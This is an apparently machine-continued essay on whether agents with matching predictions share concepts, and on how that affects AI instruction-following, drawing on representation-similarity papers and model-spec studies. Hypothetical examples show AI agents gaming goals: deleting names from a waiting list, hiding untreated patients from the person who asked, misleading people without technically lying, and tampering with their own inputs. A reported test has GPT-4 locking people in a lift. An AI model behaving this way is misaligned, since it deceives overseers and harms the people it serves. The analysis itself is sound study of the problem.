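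Defenders of this account point to how quickly children learn words. Somebody points at a cow and says "cow", and soon afterwards a toddler correctly points at a second cow. Suppose the child sees an image of a million bits, and "cow" could mean any set of such images. There would be 2^(2^1,000,000) possible meanings, and the child would need far more examples than there are atoms in the known universe to identify the right one. The child must therefore have only a few candidates in mind before hearing the word, presumably because they have already noticed which things go together.

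A small test of the account used measurements of about 150 irises. A program sorted the flowers into clusters by four measurements, such as petal length, twice, from different starting points. Knowing a flower's cluster in one run reduced the uncertainty about its cluster in the other from about 1.57 bits to about 0.22, so the two sets of clusters could nearly be translated into each other. However, both runs used the same method on the same measurements of the same flowers, so the result is weak evidence about agents who would measure different things.

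The account's defenders have only sketched how to extend it to ordinary nouns and verbs. A teacup keeps its shape as it moves, so an agent can work out the shape from any moment of the motion. Given the shape, the agent can work out the teacup's path from the motion of almost any particle in it. "Teacup" might then stand for a cluster of similar shapes, and "fall" for a cluster of similar paths. The sketch doesn't specify which features make two shapes or two paths similar, though agents with different concepts could be expected to differ on exactly this.

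One objection is that two agents never have the same data. For example, two people in a room see the same table from different angles. They can still agree about the table if each has a model of the room that doesn't depend on any viewpoint, and a record of their own position in it. But an agent whose only task is to predict its own input, as in Solomonoff induction, might organise its whole model around its own viewpoint. It might then have no variable for the table that another agent could use.

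The critic who raises this objection adds that people may think in terms of a public world largely because they have to talk to one another. On the account above, people can talk because their private concepts already match, but the critic thinks these concepts don't match by default and that language makes them comparable. A child raised among speakers would learn to think about tables in a way that others can follow, while a solitary predictor might not.

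The critic also doubts that the child must have only a few candidate meanings for a word. If a friend somewhere in the galaxy says only that they are "on the moon", someone on Earth will know where to look, because both people expect the same one of the galaxy's countless moons to be meant. Similarly, a child could in principle attach a word to any of a vast number of things and still choose correctly, as long as the child and the parent find the same few things likely.

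Defenders reply that variables with counterparts in other minds are worth understanding first, and that other variables may not matter much even to an agent that never speaks. Each side seems to be right about some words. A toddler who recognises the second cow they see hasn't had time to learn from conversation what cows have in common. But blind adults must have learned much of what they know about colour from other people's talk, so public language can evidently give people comparable concepts of things they don't perceive in the same way.

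### Networks that make the same predictions

Researchers can look inside a neural network in a way they can't look inside a person, so they can check whether two networks with the same predictions also have the same internal representations. Statisticians call part of a model identifiable if the model's predictions determine it. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that the final representation in many networks is nearly identifiable.

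Their result covers language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, as well as many image classifiers. A network of this kind turns an input x, such as the beginning of a sentence, into a list of M numbers, f(x). It also stores a list of M numbers, g(y), for each possible output y, such as the next word. To score an output, the network multiplies the two lists together number by number and adds up the products, which we can write as f(x)·g(y). The probability of the output is

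P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all outputs y′.

The proof compares two outputs, a and b. Dividing their probabilities removes the sum, and taking logarithms gives

log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

If a second network, with lists f′ and g′, gives every output the same probability, the left-hand side is the same for both networks. Therefore

f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)).

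M suitable pairs of outputs give M such equations, which are enough to calculate f(x) from f′(x). For every input x, f(x) = A f′(x), where A is the same M × M table of numbers. This invertible linear transformation can rotate, stretch or skew the space of representations, but it keeps straight lines straight and loses no information.

Suppose one network represents the weather by two numbers, the amount of rain and the amount of wind, and another represents it by their sum and difference. The first represents a certain day as (3, 1) and the second as (4, 2). If the first stores (2, 1) for the output "umbrella", that output's score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. The second can store (1.5, 0.5) and get the same score, since 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 7. No single number in the second network stands for rain, but adding its two weather numbers and halving the result gives the amount of rain.

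The theorem gives these networks something close to a dictionary. If a researcher can calculate some property, such as how much rain there is, from a weighted sum of one network's numbers, then some weighted sum of the other network's numbers also gives that property. This conclusion is stronger than any that follows from Ann's and Bob's agreement about the screen, because the theorem assumes much more about how the agents work. Both networks must calculate probabilities by the same formula, from lists of the same length, and must already share a vocabulary of outputs.

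Even with these assumptions, the theorem doesn't determine which things a network represents as similar. Suppose a network represents a seal as (0, 0), a whale as (1, 0) and a penguin as (0, 2), so the seal is nearer to the whale. A second network multiplies the first number in each representation by 4 and divides the first number stored for each output by 4. It makes all the same predictions, but the whale is now at (4, 0), so the seal is nearer to the penguin. People differ in much the same way over seals, and these two networks show that such a difference needn't affect any prediction. Exact agreement on every prediction therefore brings agreement on concepts if we count only what can be read off a representation, but not if we count similarity as part of an agent's concepts.

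Roeder and colleagues also looked at trained networks, whose predictions are never exactly the same. They gave about 2,000 sentences to four sizes of GPT-2 and measured how close the representations came to being linear transformations of one another. The final representations came much closer than those in three earlier layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. In image networks, the similarity increased with network size and the amount of training data.

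### Networks that make nearly the same predictions

Real networks agree only approximately, so it matters whether similar predictions imply similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two networks' predictions can be small without their representations being similar. This divergence is closely related to what networks usually minimise in training.

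This is because the measure gives almost no weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two networks are given a picture of a truck.

| | Truck | Ship | Horse | Ship, supposing it isn't a truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First network** | 0.9998 | 0.00019 | 0.00001 | 0.95 |
| **Second network** | 0.9998 | 0.00001 | 0.00019 | 0.05 |

The divergence between the two networks' predictions is less than a thousandth of a bit, but the first network represents trucks as close to ships, and the second represents them as close to horses. Nielsen and colleagues could bring the divergence as close to zero as they liked by rearranging the outputs in this way and making the networks more confident, without making the representations more alike. In one series of simulated pairs, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity that runs from 0 to 1 never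 rose above 0.001.

Like the two doctors who had only seen patients on a certain drug, these networks still disagree about conditional probabilities (see the last column of the table), so they don't agree in the sense the thesis requires.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. They trained the same network repeatedly, letting it represent each picture with only two numbers so that they could plot the results. Trucks always ended up next to cars, but their neighbours on the other side were ships in one run and horses in another. These two networks performed about equally well, yet their linear similarity was only 0.55, which shows that networks can be equally good at a task with different representations. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the two networks also made noticeably different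 predictions, with a divergence of about 1.1, far from zero.

In another experiment, they trained networks of different widths on simple artificial tasks, with 20 random starting points for each. Wider networks tended to have more similar predictions and representations. Large networks may therefore share tendencies that make their representations similar, even though matching predictions alone would not.

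A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), compares the networks' scores, called logits, instead of their probabilities. Logits differ a great deal when two networks assign different relative chances to ships and horses, however small those chances are. The paper proves that if the logits are close enough on average, the networks' final representations must be close to linear transformations of each other.

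It also proves that a small divergence does limit the difference in logits if no output ever has a probability below some minimum τ:

(average distance between logits)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × divergence,

where the average is a root mean square. But this limit is too weak to be much use. If τ is 0.001 and the divergence is also 0.001, the right-hand side is about 191. For comparison, take two networks with ten possible outputs, each of which gives one output a probability of 0.991 and the others 0.001. If they favour different outputs for every picture, the squared distance between their logits is only about 95. So the bound doesn't exclude even total disagreement.

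In distillation, engineers train a "student" network to copy the predictions of a "teacher", usually by minimising the divergence between their predictions. Nielsen and colleagues found that a student trained this way can match the teacher's predictions and still lose much of the structure in its representations. On a set of images with labelled attributes, a researcher could recover the attributes from a weighted sum of the numbers in the teacher's representations, but could do so far less accurately with the student's. Students trained to match the teacher's logits kept more of this structure. The result doesn't prove that the first kind of student lacks the teacher's concepts, because the information may still be present in a form that is harder to extract.

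### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that different neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are like shadows of a more fundamental reality. If the hypothesis is true, networks with different designs and training data will end up with similar concepts because they are all learning about the same world.

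Wentworth and Lorell cite this work and engineers' success in merging parts of different networks as evidence that concepts converge in practice. They also cite the fact that people understand each other at all, and that researchers find apparent representations of human concepts inside networks. The GPT-2 results and the experiments with wider networks also suggest convergence. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that learned representations often seem to stay similar despite changes in data, design and training method. Their theorems compare networks of a single kind, and they think the wider pattern still needs to be explained.

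The work on near agreement counts against the idea that networks come to represent the world alike just because they become good at predicting it, since the two networks in the truck example could both be excellent predictors. If large networks do converge, something else must contribute, such as a shared preference for certain solutions or training data varied enough to make the unlikely outputs matter.

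*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that the hypothesis conflates. Statistical identifiability means that different training runs lead to the same representation, and structural identifiability means that this representation matches the hidden causes that produced the data. Two agents could therefore agree on a representation that does not match those causes.

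On the first claim, Nelson and colleagues extend the theory beyond the final representation to earlier layers. They assume that the network's outputs are identifiable and that the later layers, which turn the representation into an output, don't stretch or squeeze distances much. If these layers change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, two training runs give the same representation up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The error is zero when L = 0, but the square root is already about 0.14 when L = 0.01 and about 0.46 when L = 0.1, so the guarantee weakens quickly. Nelson and colleagues say the condition is hard to test directly, though several common training techniques push networks towards it.

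A rotation or reflection preserves distances, so this result rules out the kind of difference that moved the seal from the whale to the penguin. But one network can still have separate numbers for rain and wind where another mixes them. To remove this difference, Nelson and colleagues apply independent component analysis, which finds directions along which the data vary independently. If rain and wind vary independently and don't both follow a normal distribution, the method will find the same two directions in both networks. Only the order and signs of the two numbers remain arbitrary.

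The second claim requires assumptions about the world as well as the network. Nelson and colleagues prove that a network can recover the true hidden causes if it can reconstruct its input perfectly and the process that turned those causes into data also preserved distances well. Researchers can check how well a network reconstructs its input, but they usually can't check whether that process preserved distances, because they would have to know the causes already.

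In one experiment, researchers studied a large network trained on microscope images of cells. Such images differ partly for biological reasons and partly because laboratories prepare cells in batches and handle each batch slightly differently. The network's original representation mixed these two kinds of difference. Independent component analysis let the researchers separate them, and predictions based on the biological part worked better on new data. Two networks trained on the original images could have agreed closely in their predictions and representations, yet both would have treated differences between batches as differences between cells.

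## What this means for following the same instruction

An agent that only makes predictions can manage with unusual concepts. An agent that follows instructions also has to choose what to do, and it may choose badly if it understands an instruction differently from the person who gave it. A hopeful argument says that this won't happen as long as the two agree on probabilities:

1. An instruction sets a condition for being carried out.
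2. For every available action, the two agents give the same probability to the condition being met if someone takes that action.
3. Each agent picks an action that makes the condition most probable.
4. Therefore each agent's choice is as good as the other's, by the lights of both.

Writing C for the condition and a for an action, the second premise is

Cr_A(C | a) = Cr_B(C | a) for every available action a.

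If the probabilities match for every action, both agents rank the same actions highest. They can choose differently only when several actions tie for highest, and then neither agent has any reason to prefer one choice to the other. The argument doesn't involve what any word means to either agent, so it seems to apply even if they have no words in common.

The second premise is stronger than it seems. Suppose Ann asks Bob to draw a red card from one of two packs. The mixed pack contains every shade from 0 to 100 equally often, and the narrow pack contains only shades from 40 to 60. Ann calls shades above 60 "red", and Bob calls shades below 40 "red". Both assign a probability of 0.4 to drawing a red card from the mixed pack and 0 to drawing one from the narrow pack, so Bob draws from the mixed pack, as Ann would have.

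But if Bob may look at the cards first, he will search the mixed pack until he finds a shade below 40. Bob assigns probability 1 to this action producing a red card, and Ann assigns 0. The more an agent can do, the more actions the premise has to cover, and the harder it is for two agents to satisfy it unless they have the same condition in mind.

### Instructions that leave the condition open

The first premise is also doubtful, because people rarely say exactly what would count as doing what they ask. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A passenger had told the robot that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly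 virus. A couple who seemed not to know this then got in and insisted on going to the lobby.

GPT-4 decided to lock the couple in the lift. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there longer might do more harm than good. The law's wording hadn't changed, and it doesn't specify how to weigh the harm of being locked in against the risk of infection.

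As with the word "extinct", an agent can treat the intended meaning as a hidden variable and assign a probability to each possible reading. But two agents will then act alike only if they weight the readings alike. Suppose locking the doors complies with the law under a protective reading, and opening them complies under a reading that counts confinement as harm. An agent that gives the protective reading a probability of 0.6 will lock the doors, and one that gives it 0.4 will open them, even if they agree on every fact about the virus.

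### How far AI models agree when they apply the same rules

Researchers have tested this kind of agreement by asking several AI models whether conduct complies with a written rule. The most direct test is in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The rules came from OpenAI's model spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the whole spec, a user's request and a response to it, then judged whether the response was compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

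Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1 per cent of the 5,000 responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5 per cent and o3 with 35.5 per cent. Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5 per cent of the responses and with Gemini on 72.4 per cent, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8 per cent. On average, two models agreed on about 72 per cent of the responses, but they would have agreed on about 52 per cent if they had flagged responses at random at the same rates. Their agreement was therefore 20 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 48. The fraction 20/48 is Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, which Zhang and colleagues give as 0.42.

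They checked the disputed cases and concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules, not oversights. Three of their examples show what the disagreements were about.

| What the response did | Found compliant by | Found non-compliant by | What they disagreed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a parent a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as requested | o3 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Whether leaving out well-established theories breaks a rule on factual accuracy |
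| Explained a simplified method for assessing loan applications, with no advice to consult a professional | Claude 4 Sonnet | o3 | Whether an educational example counts as financial advice |
| Declined to retell a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in slang and emojis | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | Whether the assistant may push back in the user's interest or should rewrite text the user supplies |

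The judges all saw the same rule, request and response. Like Ann and Bob looking at a card of shade 70, they could agree about everything they saw and still disagree about whether a word applied to it. They may also have expected different consequences from the same response, so some disagreements may not have been about meaning.

These figures probably overstate how often models would disagree in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to force a choice between two values, such as following the task and giving sound business advice. The verdicts are also cruder than probabilities. If one judge assigns a probability of 0.49 that a response is compliant and another assigns 0.51, they nearly agree, but their verdicts may be opposite.

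The same study suggests that some instructions set a condition that no available action meets. Five OpenAI models answered 1,000 of these requests, chosen at random, and all five failed the compliance check on 1.1 per cent of them. Among requests where the models' answers differed most, all five failed on 5.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues expected such varied answers to include at least one acceptable one, so they took these failures as a sign of faults in the rules. For instance, some requests could serve either research or a harmful purpose. Helping would break a safety rule, but refusing would break the rule to assume that users mean well.

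He and colleagues ran a broader test with smaller models. They adapted 56 rules from the principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, and asked five openly available models whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, at least one model dissented in more than 85 per cent of conversations. One required a response to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

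However, unanimity among five judges is a strict standard. If each judge independently departed from the usual verdict 13 per cent of the time, the five would fail to agree in about half of cases. For them to fail to agree in 85 per cent of cases, each would have to depart from it about a third of the time. So the models may have agreed fairly well about many of the 20 rules, but they did not agree well about the two worst.

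The models also interpreted rules differently. He and colleagues compared a narrow reading, which keeps to a rule's wording, with a broad one, which looks to its purpose. Where the two readings led to opposite verdicts, all five models tended to follow the broad one when not told which to use, but some did so more than others. The tendency also depended on the rule. For example, most of the models read a ban on offending non-Western cultural traditions narrowly.

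For the five rules that caused the most disagreement, He and colleagues tried 12 strategies based on the principles judges use to interpret statutes. The models usually disagreed less when given a strategy. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with a rule about humanity's benefit. Some of the disagreement therefore came from how the models approached the rules, and a further instruction could reduce it, though the models would have to interpret that instruction too.

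These two studies show that agents trained on much the same human language can differ substantially over what an English rule requires. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from the results how closely the models of late 2026 would agree.

### Agreement about observations and agreement about actions

Even if an instruction is perfectly clear and two agents have always made the same predictions, the second premise can fail, because it concerns what would happen if someone acted. Ann thought a hidden coin produced the results on their screen and Bob thought an urn did, but they gave the same probability to every sequence. Suppose someone asks them to make heads as likely as possible on the result after next, and offers them the button that forces the next result to be heads.

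Bob presses it because he thinks a forced heads makes later heads more likely. Ann may leave it alone, because she thinks a forced heads makes no difference to later results. She considers the two choices equally good and he considers hers worse, so they disagree about their options even though they agreed about what they had watched.

An instruction may also concern a hidden variable directly. If Ann says "Replace the coin if its bias is above 0.6", Bob, who has no concept of bias, can't understand her unless the screen runs long enough for the share of heads to stand in for it. Wentworth, who co-developed natural latents, calls a general form of this difficulty the pointers problem. What people want depends on hidden variables in their own models of the world, and another agent needs to know which variables in its model, if any, correspond to them.

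The pointers problem matters more because people care about things they can't observe. Someone who asks a doctor to cure an infection wants more than for the rash to disappear, and someone who asks a friend not to hurt another person's feelings wants more than a calm face. Two agents could agree perfectly about rashes and faces and still choose different treatments or different words. An instruction about a hidden variable is more likely to carry over from one agent's concepts to the other's if the variable is a natural latent for both.

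### When an agent's concepts change

Even if two agents understand an instruction alike today, one of them may later learn something that changes its concepts. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal depends on its model of the world, or "ontology". The agent has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, its old goal no longer specifies which states of the world are better than others.

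The same difficulty arises if we identify a proposition with a set of possible situations. The set covers only the situations the agent could distinguish when it received the instruction. If the agent later recognises new situations, someone has to decide whether they belong to the set.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal by finding the closest match between the old model and the new one. A good match lets each model reproduce the other's predictions about what the agent will sense and where its actions will lead. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to reach the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A computer search found the following translation, with figures rounded.

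| New position | Corresponds to old position | Score for "stand at the right end" | Score for "stand in a middle position" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation preserves the original goal, and the agent goes to the new right-hand end. The last column applies the same translation to a different instruction. Positions 2 and 3 were equally close to the middle of the old corridor, so nobody could have asked for anything more exact. Position 3 is the exact middle of the new corridor, but the translation gives positions 2, 3 and 4 the same score. Someone who asked the agent to stand in the middle might well want position 3, but the agent can't infer that from the original goal.

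An agent can avoid the problem if its goal mentions only what it senses, because its possible inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world. An agent with a goal about its own inputs may also tamper with whatever produces them. He presents his method as a starting point that works only for simple models. Even so, the corridor example shows that an agent can still follow an instruction after its concepts change. This works best when the instruction concerns something that can be identified in both models, such as the end of the corridor.

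### Choosing one plan from a million

Real agents will rarely agree exactly, so it matters how much a small disagreement can affect their choices. Suppose Ann asks Bob to halve a hospital's waiting list. She means half as many people waiting for treatment, but he thinks she means half as many names on the list. Of the million plans he can consider, 999,000 shorten the list by treating people, and Ann and Bob give each of these the same probability of success. The other 1,000 plans remove names without treating anyone.

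Ann and Bob agree on 99.9 per cent of the plans, and their probabilities differ by at most 0.001 on average. If they compared their answers on 100 plans chosen at random, they would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no difference.

Now Bob looks for the plan most likely to succeed. The best ordinary plan has a probability of 0.98, since treating so many people could go wrong. One of the disputed plans deletes every second name. Bob gives it 0.999 and therefore chooses it, while Ann gives it 0. Disputed plans are rare, but Bob isn't choosing at random, so a single disputed plan that ranks highest on his reading is enough to determine his choice.

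This outcome is not inevitable. If disputed plans were no more likely than others to come top in Bob's ranking, the probability of his choosing one would be only 1 in 1,000. But a misreading often creates shortcuts, as deleting a name is easier than treating a patient. Suppose that each disputed plan independently had a 1 in 100 chance of outranking every ordinary plan. The probability that at least one of them did would be

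1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.99996.

A more thorough search increases the danger. If Bob considered only 100 plans chosen at random, he probably wouldn't come across a disputed one. Tests on familiar cases give little protection, because the disputed plans may be ones nobody has tried, just as "green" and "grue" differ only on unobserved emeralds.

The hopeful argument does survive small disagreements if they are small for every plan. Suppose Ann's and Bob's probabilities never differ by more than ε. Let b be the plan Bob chooses and a the plan Ann would have chosen. Then

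P_A(b) ≥ P_B(b) − ε ≥ P_B(a) − ε ≥ P_A(a) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because Bob ranks b at least as high as a. If ε is 0.01, the probability of success Ann assigns to Bob's choice is at most 0.02 lower than the one she assigns to her own. The problem in the hospital arises because the two agents' probabilities are close on average but far apart on a few plans. Most evidence that two agents agree, such as similar test scores, is about the average.

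### Whether safe instruction-following needs so close a match

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Carlsmith argues that AI systems with somewhat alien concepts could still follow instructions safely. He accepts that small errors can be disastrous in an AI that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can. But he thinks we should aim for AI systems that refuse to break instructions or seize power, and that their concepts don't need to match ours as exactly.

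Carlsmith suggests that following instructions is more like picking out pictures of cats than producing the most cat-like image possible. Someone following instructions can identify all the options compatible with a common-sense reading and choose one of them, just as someone can identify all the pictures in a set that contain cats and choose one of those. Image classifiers are good at identifying cats, even in unfamiliar pictures, although they make mistakes no person would make. Producing the most cat-like image possible would require a concept much closer to ours. Similarly, an honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action available.

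This contradicts the third premise of the hopeful argument, and it can protect Bob from his misreading. Suppose he accepts any plan he gives a probability above 0.9, and 100,000 plans pass. Even if these include all 1,000 disputed plans, a plan chosen at random from them will be disputed only 1 per cent of the time.

However, agents usually have a reason to choose one acceptable plan over another. If Bob picks the easiest plan that passes, he may well delete the names after all, since that takes almost no effort. Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor". An AI that wants to make money but refuses to lie may find a way to mislead people that doesn't count as lying by its own standard. So a filter helps only if the agent's other aims don't favour the plans that the filter wrongly lets through.

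Carlsmith also argues that a difference in concepts need not be dangerous. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If the first AI is safe partly because it won't lie to gain power, the second may be safe too, because schmonesty may also rule out such lies. People also disagree about what honesty requires in far-fetched cases, and we still trust some of them in unusual situations. Even an AI that searched for the most "schmonest" action would not necessarily find one that involved taking over the world.

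This is a persuasive reply to anyone who thinks that every mismatch leads to catastrophe. But its conclusion is only that the agent will avoid the worst actions, which is weaker than the hopeful argument's conclusion that the agent will choose as well as we would. Carlsmith admits that alien concepts make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and that an AI's concept of lying might no longer apply if the AI changed its ontology. He also thinks that relying on AI systems more intelligent than people would be extremely dangerous if those systems had strange motives.

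### Whether human concepts can be translated at all

Carlsmith assumes that an AI can represent our instructions well enough to tell which actions follow them. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, considers what would follow if it couldn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, has argued that advanced AI systems won't think in human concepts. In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept into the system's internal language might be too long for the system to hold. The system then couldn't follow instructions reliably, even if it were willing to, because it couldn't represent what they meant.

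Wentworth calls the extreme case an oversimplification. If Yudkowsky were right, Wentworth would expect translations to exist but be long, so engineers would need great precision to install them. He thinks there is about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this, and otherwise expects most human concepts to have reasonably short translations.

Suppose Una and Vic both use Solomonoff induction, but with different programming languages. Una's predictions could come close to Vic's as long as a translator between the languages exists, even if she never identifies it. But to do what Vic asks, she has to find the right translation of his request and act on it.

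In a comment on Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky says he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the world it has to predict. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on how the thinker's own mind works. For example, people call something "easy to understand" partly because they know what mental effort is like. An AI might have no notion of effort and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. Yudkowsky thinks human values and the willingness to accept correction are largely concepts of this sort.

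Another commenter replies that an AI that predicts people will need to represent what they find easy and what they value, because their behaviour depends on both. It could represent these things without using them to sort its own problems, much as a blind adult can know which things are red. The commenter adds that an AI that represents human values need not share them. A third commenter asks whether any two people would face the same problem, since their brains differ too. The later discussion makes the difference between people and AI systems seem like one of degree, but it doesn't settle how large a difference is too large.

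If an AI can predict how people use their words, it might follow an instruction by deferring to the speaker, as the patient could use "arthritis" for whatever condition his doctor meant. But an agent can predict what Ann will say very well without aiming at what her words refer to. If Bob chooses the plan most likely to make Ann say "The waiting list is half as long", he may choose one that hides the untreated patients from her. To follow her instruction, he has to predict what she would say if she knew all the relevant facts, and he needs some way to tell which facts those are.

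In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever ask what we could do if an AI's internal states had contents that no human sentence expresses. They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather reports and traffic data to find out why people in a town are dying younger. It identifies a cause that fits none of our categories, such as disease or violence. We might learn to use the system's category, or look for a human concept that serves a similar purpose.

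They apply this to Asimov's First Law. An AI without our concepts of injury and harm could not follow exactly that law, but it might have another concept that served the same purpose. To find out, they suggest asking whether facts about human flourishing help determine what the concept means, and whether it plays a role similar to that of our distinction between a good life and a bad one. This is a reasonable way to find candidate concepts, but it would not show that a candidate agreed with "harm" on the rare plans that an agent might select.

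In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund distinguishes three kinds of alien content among the cases that Cappelen and Dever describe. An AI might have strange predicates like "grue", build sentences from parts that are neither names nor predicates, or use something other than sentences with truth conditions. Eklund doesn't consider strange predicates truly alien, because a language that contains them still has the same structure as ours. He believes languages with alien structures are possible. He also raises the possibility that an AI's English sentences could be alien underneath, because the system processes them so differently, but stresses that this is speculation and faces many problems.

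The differences between agents matter for following instructions in almost the reverse order of how alien Eklund finds them. An agent whose sentences contained no names or predicates could still give the right probability to a hospital's waiting list being half as long, as long as one of its sentences was true in the same situations as Ann's. An agent whose contents had no truth conditions would be a real problem for the hopeful argument, because it might have nothing that corresponds to a condition being met. But strange predicates, which Eklund finds least alien, are enough to make an agent delete the names of untreated patients from the list.

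*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) concludes that researchers should align AI systems' concepts with ours before trying to align their values. In one example, an adult and a young child watch someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child, who doesn't yet have the concept of volume, believes the tall glass has more juice in it. Both may want to share the juice fairly, but they will disagree about how to do it.

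The example supports their view, but it also shows a way to avoid the problem. The adult can hand the child two identical glasses and say, "Fill them to the same line." The child can follow this instruction without the concept of volume, because it refers only to something they can both see. This works when the adult already knows a visible test that guarantees the result. It fails when we can only say what we want by using a concept the other agent lacks, or when the agent can pass the test without producing the result.

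Rane and colleagues don't require identical concepts. People imagine different apples when they hear the word "apple" and still understand each other, and they correct misunderstandings as they talk. Conversation is also a good remedy for the selection problem. Ann doesn't have to compare readings with Bob on a million plans, since he will carry out only one. If he describes that plan before he acts, she will see that deleting names is not what she meant. But she has to be able to recognise the fault from his description, and if he tells her only that the plan will "halve the waiting list", she will approve it.
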